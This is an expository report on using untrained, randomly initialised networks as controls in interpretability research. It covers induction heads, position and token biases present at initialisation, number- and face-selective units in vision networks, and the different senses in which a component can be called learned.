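# Randomly initialised baselines in interpretability: when a component counts as learned

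## Components, starting weights and the case for an untrained control

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside the network. Papers in the field often claim both that a trained network contains an identifiable part with a particular function, such as continuing a repeated phrase, and that training produced that part. The second claim needs its own evidence, because a network can show a good deal of structure before any training as a result of how engineers wired it and what text it receives. Researchers usually test this claim with a randomly initialised baseline. They run the same analysis on a second network of the same design, whose weights are random numbers, and check whether the part appears there too.

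Most of this work now concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next. The model first replaces each input token with its embedding, a vector from a table with one row per vocabulary token. Each position in the text then has a running vector, which starts as the embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into logits.

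Attention layers and MLP layers alternate, each adding its output to the stream. An attention layer has several heads running in parallel, which are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, then rescales the results to be positive and sum to one, which gives the attention weights. The head uses these weights to average what it reads from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that its attention weight on that token is large.

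An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get the layer's contribution to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, although they left these layers out of their own models to keep the mathematics tractable.

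Information in the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. A token's embedding is therefore still present many layers later, summed with everything added since. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

### Starting weights, steps and checkpoints

Before training, a program fills all of these matrices with random numbers, commonly drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, in a step called random initialisation. A number called the seed fixes all the random draws in a run, including the starting weights, so two runs with different seeds begin as different networks of the same design.

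In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program computes the loss, which is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Some developers publish a series of checkpoints. The Pythia suite, a family of open language models, includes the step-0 checkpoint, which contains the weights before the first update.

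The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates. An untrained control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Researchers use it to try to estimate how much of a finding the architecture and starting weights would produce without the updates.

### Heads, features and circuits

In this report, a component is any part of a network that a study singles out. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious candidates because the architecture already separates them. However, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore turned to features, which are usually directions in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes on a given input) that track one property of the text. A popular tool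 for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues concede that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Neurons also remain a viable unit of study, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

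A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one task together. The best-known example contains the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in transformers with two attention layers. Take a sequence of four arbitrary words, repeated:

lamp river seven grey lamp river seven grey

Suppose the model is predicting the word after the second "lamp". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head (one that attends mostly to the token before the current one) attended from the first "river" to the first "lamp" and wrote into the stream at "river" a record that "lamp" came before. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "lamp", which matches the key at the first "river" because that key contains this record. The head attends to "river", copies it, and raises the logit for "river". The same process predicts "seven" one position later, and so on. A single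 attention layer cannot do this in the ordinary architecture, since the induction head needs the previous-token head's output as its input.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a definition that researchers can apply to any model. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that knowledge of which words usually follow others doesn't help. Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by behaviour alone because tracing the mechanism through the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers. Their definition therefore also includes any heads that behave this way through a different mechanism. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The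 Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe related heads that copy whole multi-token words rather than single tokens.

A prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head shows the property. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), for example, computes one on sampled tokens repeated twice. The simplest version is the average attention weight, over the second half of the sequence, on the token that prefix matching picks out. In the example above, it averages four weights: from the fifth token to the second, the sixth to the third, the seventh to the fourth and the eighth to the fifth. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far scores the average of 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, or about 0.16. With fifty random tokens repeated once, the same even attention scores about 0.014. A score of 0.16 is therefore no better than even attention on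 the shorter sequence but more than ten times the even-attention score on the longer one, so readers need a baseline to compare it with.

### The argument for an untrained control

Suppose a study finds a head with a high prefix-matching score and concludes that the model learned it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The trained network has a component with a high score.
2. No component of the control scores comparably.
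3. The control differs from the trained network only in what training put into the weights.
4. The analysis does not itself supply the structure it reports.

Therefore training produced the component.

This is the logic of any controlled experiment. The conclusion is hard to reject if all four premises hold, but each of them can be false.

A component's high score may be due to luck, since the best of a thousand heads will score fairly high by chance. An untrained control may also score just as well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, an automatic test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from the trained models. The control may differ from the trained network in more than training. If it comes from a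 new seed, the two networks started from different weights, and the trained one may have had something like the component from the start. Finally, researchers may credit the network with computing a property that their own analysis computed, which can happen when they fit a powerful classifier to the activations.

The control often exposes the last problem, because a classifier that can compute anything should succeed on random activations too. But it can fail to do so when the trained activations merely keep the identity of each word in a form that is easier to read. The classifier can then work out, say, whether a noun is plural from the trained network and fail on the random one, although neither network computed plurality. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the trained network had learned to compute it, so the argument still needs the separate premise about the analysis.

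### What the argument leaves open

Even when it succeeds, the argument establishes only that the component owes its existence to training. Papers frequently go on to say something stronger.

Researchers may say that a component appeared at a particular time, but comparing the finished network with an untrained one can't show when. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads form early in training, in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They could date this only because they had saved many snapshots during training. For their large models they had about 15, and they warn that two changes happening together is weaker evidence when the snapshots are so far apart.

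To show that a property of the training data is responsible for a component, a researcher would have to train a model on data without that property. The architecture evidently also has a large effect on what training produces. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which gives a single layer the shifted keys that induction requires. One-layer models with this change developed a marked ability to use earlier context to predict later tokens better, which ordinary one-layer models barely acquire. When the team trained some small models on a different dataset, the abrupt change during training appeared in the same way, so it did not depend on one corpus.

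Researchers may instead say that the network uses the component. Testing this requires an intervention, typically ablation, in which the researcher removes a head and observes how the output changes. Olsson and colleagues did this in small models and found that nearly all of the attention-only models' ability to benefit from context came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) extended the test to large, widely used models by removing the 1% and then the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, and concluded that these heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found that models without their token-level induction heads paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. None of these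 results depends on whether training produced the heads, and a head produced entirely by training could still have no effect on the output.

### Random filters and random encoders

The untrained baseline is older than the transformer. *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009) reported a surprisingly strong one in computer vision. Its networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and then pool neighbouring responses. With random filters and a simple linear classifier on top, a one-layer network averaged 53% accuracy on Caltech101, a standard set of object photographs. Training the filters raised that to 54.2%.

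In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) asked why random filters can work well for recognising objects. They analysed units that square a filter's responses and add them up. For a version in which the filter wraps around at the image's edges, they proved that such a unit responds most to a plain wave pattern at the filter's strongest frequency, regardless of the wave's position. Random filters also have a strongest frequency, so a random unit is selective for frequency and insensitive to small shifts. Both properties help in recognising objects. To check that sliding one filter across the image mattered, they compared these networks with others that used a different random filter at every location. The sliding version did better by 3.8 percentage points on one image set and 1.5 on another.

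Training still improved accuracy. On small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, the best trained architecture reached 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with better-chosen filter and pooling sizes. Saxe and colleagues proposed that researchers routinely report random-weight performance, to separate the architecture's contribution from that of learning, and average it over several initialisations because single draws vary a good deal.

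Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) brought the same comparison to language research in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. They studied encoders, networks that compress a sentence into one vector, and trained probes (small classifiers) to read ten linguistic properties from the vectors. They tested both trained encoders and encoders with random weights. The table gives some of the probes' accuracies, in percent, for an encoder that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value each unit reaches.

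| Property the probe reads | Majority guess | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate English to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top-level grammatical structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether someone has swapped a noun or verb for an odd one | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

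In the last row, most of the success at spotting a word that does not belong came from how the sentence was summarised. Keeping only the encoder's final state, instead of the largest values, lowered the untrained score on that task to 51.1. Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain the untrained encoder's success. Without the untrained column, the result would appear to come from learning to translate. In the grammatical rows, training did help, though far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest, and it made individual words harder to recover.

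The random encoders in their control still received word vectors that a separate program, fastText, had already learned from large amounts of text. The comparison therefore isolates what training the encoder added to good word vectors, but it does not measure how much of the 73.3 an encoder with random word vectors would have reached.

Others took up the idea quickly. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show which parts of an input matter to a network, before and after randomising the network's weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating such comparisons as formal hypothesis tests and cites Conneau and colleagues as a forerunner of this proposal.

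Elhage and colleagues used a random baseline in early work on transformer interpretability. To find heads that copy, they multiplied out the matrix from the attended token, through the head, to the logits, and looked at its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and their randomly initialised weights did. In their trained one-layer model, the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads were clearly skewed towards positive values. They took this as strong evidence of copying, not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

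## What networks already do before any training

The argument for using an untrained network as a control assumes that the network lacks the component. This assumption can be wrong, because a network with random weights already does quite a lot. Random layers preserve much of the information in the token embeddings, which a probe can then read, and sparse structure, which an SAE can then find. They also add their own patterns to whatever input they receive. Researchers have worked out the causes of two such patterns in language models in some detail.

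### The start and end of a context

Language models often use information at the start and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Liu and colleagues described this "lost in the middle" effect in 2023, and most explanations since then have attributed it to behaviour learned in training or to the way models encode position. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a similar U-shaped pattern from two features of the architecture.

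Causal masking lets each position attend to itself and to earlier positions, but not to later ones. With random weights, the dot products between queries and keys are all close to zero, so a head spreads its attention almost evenly over the positions the mask allows. The fourth token, for example, gives about a quarter of its attention to each of the first four tokens. After one layer, the fourth position therefore holds a nearly equal average of all four. In the second layer, it averages four vectors that are already averages. The first token contributed to all four of these vectors and the fourth token to only one, so the first now counts for much more.

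The other feature is the residual connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream. They carry part of the last token's own embedding to the top of the network without any averaging.

The calculated percentage shares of influence on the last position in a four-token text are as follows. The bottom row assumes that each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from the average.

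| | First token | Second token | Third token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers of averaging | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |

The bottom row is already a lopsided U. By Chowdhury's account, Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that causal masking favours early tokens, but their model had no residual connections and predicted that all influence would end up on the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues (2026) added residual connections and obtained a U. They took the strength of those connections from pretrained networks, so they couldn't show that the U precedes training, whereas Chowdhury's derivation uses nothing from a trained model.

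After *H* layers of pure averaging over a long text, a token a fraction *x* of the way through has influence (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!, where 1 is an even share. With one layer, every token has equal influence. With more layers, influence grows without limit towards the start of the text and shrinks sharply elsewhere. At 24 layers, a token halfway through would have about 10^−26 of an even share. Its influence in real networks is nowhere near that small, because residual connections let signals skip the averaging in some layers and join it in others. Chowdhury's phrase "factorial dead zone" therefore describes the averaging alone much better than the whole architecture.

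To check the theory, Chowdhury gave random weights to Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, and measured how strongly a small change to the embedding at each of 2,048 input positions would change the logits at the last position. The measured and predicted curves had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which researchers have often blamed for the weak influence of middle positions, made almost no difference. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, but rotating a random vector gives another random vector, so RoPE cannot favour any position when the weights are random. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, had the same U-shaped curve.

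Chowdhury then compared random and pretrained versions of Qwen2-0.5B on 200 sequences from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. Both versions had a U-shaped influence curve. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one in the random model, and about 1,000 times in the pretrained model. The pretrained model's curve also had sharp local spikes and a broader rise at the end, covering the last 10 to 15% of the text.

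To test whether the spikes were another effect of position, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, with no separators, so that every sequence changed subject at the same places. The pretrained model's curve spiked every 300 tokens, at the boundaries, while the random model's curve stayed smooth. The measurement therefore captures both the concentration of influence at the two ends of the sequence, which needs no training, and the response to a change of subject, which training produced.

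The built-in part does not depend on what the tokens are. An untrained head attends evenly, so it cannot match prefixes, and its prefix-matching score should be close to the values worked out earlier for even attention.

Chowdhury goes further and concludes that the pretrained model's weak middle comes from its architecture and that standard training fails to remove it. The comparison doesn't establish this. A trained head's attention is often far from even, so the averaging argument no longer describes it. Nearby words also help so much with prediction that training would probably favour them in any architecture. The valley also became about ten times deeper. Some of it may remain from the starting state and some may be learned, and the matching shape of the two curves doesn't show how much comes from each. Chowdhury also trained a fresh copy of the model for 100 steps on 50 documents. Spikes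 emerged within about 50 steps while the middle sank further relative to the last token, which is consistent with either explanation. As Chowdhury acknowledges, this kind of influence is not the same as retrieval accuracy, so linking the U-shaped curve to the original "lost in the middle" findings is still an inference.

### A favourite next token

A transformer with random weights can predict some tokens far more often than others, even when its input is random. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 random strings of tokens to a small, untrained model in the style of GPT-2. One token was the top prediction 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token would be if predictions were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000.

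The size of the effect depends heavily on the architecture. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, the top token's share of the predictions was between 4% and 10%, and it grew with the length of the string. In a small model built like LLaMA-2, the share was only 0.06% to 0.09%. If 10,000 tokens were drawn uniformly at random, the most frequent one would make up about 0.04% of them. Li and colleagues call the preference "highly consistent and robust" across architectures, but these numbers only show that the effect is detectable in both families and large in the GPT-2-style model.

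The top-ranked token depends on the seed. Li and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and redrew the other weights with two seeds per model. In the large model, the two seeds gave different top tokens, and each seed's top token was the same at every string length. In the small GPT-2-style model, one seed's top token changed whenever the length did.

The cause is that the final vectors at the last position, just before the logits, point in similar directions even for unrelated random strings. Li and colleagues call this contraction and measure it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model computes each token's logit by comparing the final vector with that token's vector in the output matrix, so a direction common to all strings raises the same few logits every time. Across 100 random models, the token best aligned with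 the common direction was also the most frequently predicted in 76% of cases.

To find the source of the contraction, Li and colleagues built 12-layer networks with only attention layers, only MLP layers, or both, and fed them random vectors in place of embeddings. The average similarity between strings was 0.0001 with attention alone, 0.25 with MLP layers alone and 0.46 with both. The attention-only network also did not favour any token. So the MLP layers start the contraction and attention strengthens it.

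In the MLP layers, the nonlinear function between the two matrices makes the outputs for unrelated inputs similar. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A neuron's output is therefore positive on average whatever the input, and the second matrix turns this constant average into a constant direction. For a simplified MLP layer with ReLU, Li and colleagues proved that the outputs for two unrelated inputs have an expected similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, and that the similarity approaches 1 as more layers are added. With tanh, a function that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, it stays at 0. GPT-2 uses a smoother relative of ReLU called GELU, which is nearly symmetric for very small inputs, but the normalisation step before each MLP layer makes the inputs large enough for the asymmetry to matter.

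Attention strengthens the contraction by averaging evenly over positions, which also produces the position bias. Averaging over many positions cancels the differences between their vectors and keeps what they share. In the simplified setting, similarity was 0.98 after one MLP layer followed by plain averaging over 128 positions, and 0.49 after two MLP layers.

A direction that is active on nearly every input of a trained model may have been present before training, and a researcher who finds one would need to rule this out. A control network initialised with a new seed will help only partly, because it will have a different common direction.

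These starting preferences also leave traces in the trained model, and they account for some of the differences between trained networks. Li and colleagues trained four small LLaMA-style models on about 10 billion tokens each, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. By comparing outputs on random inputs, they could match every trained model to its own starting weights, and they found no match in the mismatched pairs of trained model and starting weights they tried. The correlations are weak, and detecting them requires a statistical test over many output dimensions.

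The architecture can also shape a behaviour that the untrained network doesn't show. Trained language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Untrained heads attend almost evenly, so comparing against an untrained network would correctly identify attention sinks as a product of training. But Li and colleagues trace them back to this almost even averaging. The first position averages over itself alone, while position *i* averages over *i* vectors, which shrinks the typical size of its output by a factor of √*i*. The first token is therefore an outlier before training starts.

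They then trained small LLaMA-style models for 200,000 steps with an extra scaling factor that evens out these sizes. In the more successful version, attention sinks almost disappeared. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed, going from 21.3 to 21.0 on one test set and from 30.4 to 30.5 on another. The experiment links attention sinks to the averaging, but because the factor is part of the architecture throughout training, it doesn't show that the averaging matters specifically at initialisation.

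### Number and face units in vision networks

Vision researchers had argued about untrained networks some years earlier, over a question that was originally about brains. Newborn infants respond to differences in quantity and prefer to look at face-like patterns, so some selectivity may come from wiring and need no experience. Researchers can't raise an infant without visual experience, but they could test this idea in untrained artificial networks.

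The number debate began with Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), who showed pictures of dots to a network trained only to name objects in photographs. The 336 images covered 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30, in three styles that controlled for size, density and shape, with seven images for each combination. A unit (artificial neuron) counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between styles, and if the two factors did not interact. The significance threshold was p < 0.01. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. On average, their response curves closely resembled those of neurons in monkeys.

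Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) then reported, in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, that number-selective units also exist in networks with random weights. Their university, KAIST, presented this as evidence that innate functions can arise from the statistics of the wiring "even in the complete absence of learning". *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports the same for an object-recognition network before its training, with a third of the number-selective units tuned to an empty picture. The untrained network differed from the trained one in that the numbers its units responded to most clustered at the two ends of the range, and its responses were more variable.

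Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, had by then rejected the original finding. They ran the same test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed, more than in the trained network. When they added images, the share in the object-trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. It also fell rapidly in the untrained network. Zhang and Wu attributed the initial results to chance, because there were so few images relative to the huge number of units.

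But chance accounts for only a small part of this result. If the units produced only noise, about 1% of them, or some 370 units, would pass the test however many images the researcher used. The observed share was about ten times that with few images and fell below it with many. A better explanation is the other half of the criterion, which requires that a unit show no significant effect of style. With few images, the test misses a modest response to dot size or density and the unit passes, but with many images it detects the response and the unit fails. So the units in both networks did respond to the pictures, but not to number alone.

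A network trained to classify number can meet the criterion on a large set of images. Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to classify the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still met the criterion with 100 images per combination. These test images were drawn in the same way as the training images. When they made the dots vary 50% more in size, the network's accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 64.2%, so even this network had not learned number in a very general sense.

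The evidence for face units is less likely to be due to chance. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) showed 100 randomly initialised versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four other kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded more strongly to faces (p < 0.001, with no correction for the number of units tested). Chance alone would produce about 43 at most. More importantly, Baek and colleagues tested these units on faces not used to select them, including pictures from two other studies and computer-generated faces. The units again responded more to faces than to other objects, which units selected by chance would not do. They did not respond more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so the arrangement of the parts mattered.

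Face-selective units were almost absent from the first two layers and became more common with depth. They persisted when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value. In an earlier conference version, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues found them in a network with randomly permuted weights.

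"Face unit" may not be the right name. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These units were more numerous for categories whose images the random network grouped tightly, and the images that activated them most tended to have a simple layout. Baek and colleagues suggest that faces may be just another object with a simple and distinctive configuration. A classifier could also tell faces from other objects using only the units selective for those other objects.

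Training the networks on ordinary photographs with faces added reduced the number of face-selective units. The remaining units were more selective on average, and a classifier using them detected faces better than before training. Training on photographs with recognisable faces removed left fewer and less selective units, and detection fell below the untrained level. Someone who only counted units would have concluded that training on faces weakened the networks' response to them.

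In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) followed individual units through number training. Their network had already learned to recognise objects, so its weights were not random, but it had never been trained to count. Number training raised its accuracy on pictures of one to nine dots from 13.1%, close to chance, to 99.6%. Of the top-layer units that were number-selective before this training, only 2.9% kept the number they responded to most, while 80% stopped being selective and 17% switched to a different number. Ablating the units that kept their preferred number did not reduce accuracy, so the trained network did not depend on them.

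More recent studies have cast doubt on counting number-selective units at all. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) replaced the dots with everyday objects and used 16,000 test images. In a network trained to recognise objects, 0.39% of the units passed the selectivity test, compared with 0.05% in a network trained on number, even though the second network was much better at classifying number and the first was poor at it. They suggest that networks represent number in the joint activity of many units. They also cite *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, in which Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) used photorealistic scenes. Units chosen for their response to dots predicted the number of objects in these scenes no better than chance, and leaving out number-selective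 units made it easier to read number from the rest of the network.

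## What it means for a component to be learned

Untrained vision networks contain face-selective units, and training on photographs with faces leaves fewer but more selective ones. Whether the trained network learned its face units depends on which of at least four meanings of "learned" we use.

A component is *created* if it was absent before training and present after it. It is *strengthened* if it was already present and training raised its score. It is *unlocked* if its initial weights could already perform its function, but only after training changed other parts of the network to give it suitable inputs. It is *replaceable* if training changed its weights but the initial weights would have worked just as well.

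Comparing scores at the starting and final weights distinguishes some of these cases. Distinguishing the others requires a hybrid network, in which the component has its starting weights and everything else has trained weights.

| | Score at the start | Score at the end | Score in the hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | Chance | High | Chance |
| Strengthened | Above chance | Higher | Below the final score |
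| Unlocked | Chance | High | High, if the other parts trained around the component |
| Replaceable | Any | High | About the same as the final score |

Without the hybrid, a created component looks the same as an unlocked one, because both go from chance to a high score.

### A head start that training amplifies

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. With 23 as the fixed number, 15 plus 12 gives 4. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a small network with 512 neurons on this task. Each neuron has one input weight for every number from 0 to 22 and one output weight for every possible answer. After training, each neuron's input weights trace a cosine wave, and its output weights trace another with the same frequency.

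Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves of different frequencies, so a neuron's random starting weights already contain all 11 frequencies in varying amounts. All the waves grow during training, but a wave grows faster if it is large and if its peaks in the input weights line up in the right way with its peaks in the output weights, so a small early advantage soon becomes large. For a simplified version of the network with small starting weights, He and colleagues proved that the frequency with the largest starting size and the best alignment comes to dominate the neuron.

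Whether training created or strengthened this component depends on how the researcher describes it. Training created "a neuron tuned to one frequency", because if the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution, the strongest of the 11 frequencies initially accounts for only about 27% of the neuron's wave power on average. Training strengthened "this neuron's wave at frequency 5", which was already present. An untrained control with a new seed would show the same 27% average, but its neurons would have different strongest frequencies. Only the step-0 checkpoint can show that a particular neuron's final frequency was already its strongest before training.

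### Which heads form the induction circuit

Starting weights can also influence where a component forms without giving it a measurable score. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a transformer with three layers and one head per layer has three possible pairs. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied how the starting weights affect which pair of heads forms the circuit. Their model read four pairs of tokens, then the first token of one of those pairs, and had to predict the second. The tokens' embeddings changed with every sequence, so memorising pairs did not help.

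Musat and colleagues describe each circuit by three directions in weight space. One makes the earlier head attend to the previous token, another makes the later head match the current token against what the earlier head wrote, and the last passes the retrieved token to the output. The three circuits share some directions, so there are seven in total. In several thousand runs, the team initialised five of them at zero and the other two at random strengths. Those two are the matching directions through which head 2 reads from head 1 and head 3 reads from head 2. After training, the team rebuilt the model with only one circuit's directions at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

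Heads 2 and 3 tended to win when the matching direction between them started out strong, as one might expect. But heads 1 and 3 benefited from a strong link between heads 1 and 2, which their circuit doesn't use, and heads 1 and 2 seemed to need strong links both with each other and between heads 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that some circuits help each other and others compete. The two circuits that start from head 1 are compatible, because both need head 1 to attend to the previous token and they do their matching in different layers. The circuit of heads 2 and 3 competes with both. It needs head 2 to attend to the previous token, while the circuit of heads 1 and 2 needs head 2 for matching. It also needs head 3 to read from head 2, while the circuit of heads 1 and 3 needs it to read from head 1. A strong link between heads 2 and 3 may therefore help heads 1 and 2 to win by holding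 back the circuit of heads 1 and 3.

The directions leading to the output started at zero in every run, so at first no head could copy anything. Training therefore created the induction circuit, although the starting weights influenced which heads formed it. A researcher who measured only copying at step 0 would have found all the heads equal. However, Musat and colleagues used a very artificial setting. They fixed the matrices that heads use to write to the stream, and after every step they removed any change outside the seven directions. Ordinary transformers may not behave the same way.

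### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much a transformer can do if training never changes its layers. They gave a two-layer transformer random weights and froze its attention and MLP layers. They trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings (vectors that encode each token's position) and the output matrix that produces the logits. For modular addition, this left about 204,000 trainable weights and 25.2 million frozen ones. They tested the model on examples it had not trained on.

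The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs, in percent. Width is the number of entries in each residual stream vector.

| Task | Embeddings only, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings only, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Associative recall: finding the value paired with a marker, among up to 30 pairs | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
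| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100 | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100 |

A random head can do associative recall because its attention depends on the vectors it receives as well as on its weights. With typical embeddings it attends almost evenly, but a 1,024-dimensional space contains pairs of directions for which the frozen query and key matrices give a large dot product. If two tokens should match, training can move their embeddings towards such a pair. In the recall task, Zhong and Andreas saw both steps of an induction circuit. Values attended to their markers in the first layer, and the final marker attended to the right value in the second.

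Zhong and Andreas's general explanation is "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings keep the network's activity within a few directions where the random layers happen to compute the right function. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variance of the embeddings and 45% after the second layer. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the computation was not confined to a small group of neurons.

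Fully trained models can show this concentration too. In the recall task, ten directions accounted for 84% of the variance after the first layer of the fully trained model, but only 30% in the random one. In a better test of the explanation, Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32, which suggests that the method works only for computations that fit into a few dimensions.

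Memorising arbitrary facts does not fit this description, and random layers do badly at it. A random transformer of width 128 recalled 4.5% of 262,144 random associations, while a fully trained one recalled 80.5%. The random model had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 in the trained model.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training. This fairly describes the individual heads, which training unlocked, but it is less convincing for the whole algorithm. In modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers on circles, as fully trained models do, which turns addition into rotation. A good part of the algorithm is therefore in the trained weights. The random layers did not carry out the algorithms for modular addition or recall on ordinary inputs. When Zhong and Andreas trained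 only the output matrix and left the embeddings random, accuracy was 0.4% on new modular additions, no better than guessing, and 17.7% on recall.

Random networks can also be given too much credit. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make even a fully random transformer compute a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, weighted by how close they are to the query. If well-chosen inputs can make random weights compute so many functions, we learn little about any one function by showing that it was already there. It is more useful to find out which functions are easy to reach, and at what width and depth.

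Depth is a serious limit for frozen random transformers. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, repeated embedding-only training on ten-digit addition and got 100% accuracy with two layers but only 23.5% with eight. They attribute the drop to different tokens' vectors becoming more alike as they pass through more random layers, much like the contraction of unrelated strings described earlier. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports similar trouble with a frozen random transformer of six layers. On one task, its loss stayed at the level of random guessing through 50,000 steps. On copying and addition, it learned something but did worse than frozen layers from a pretrained model.

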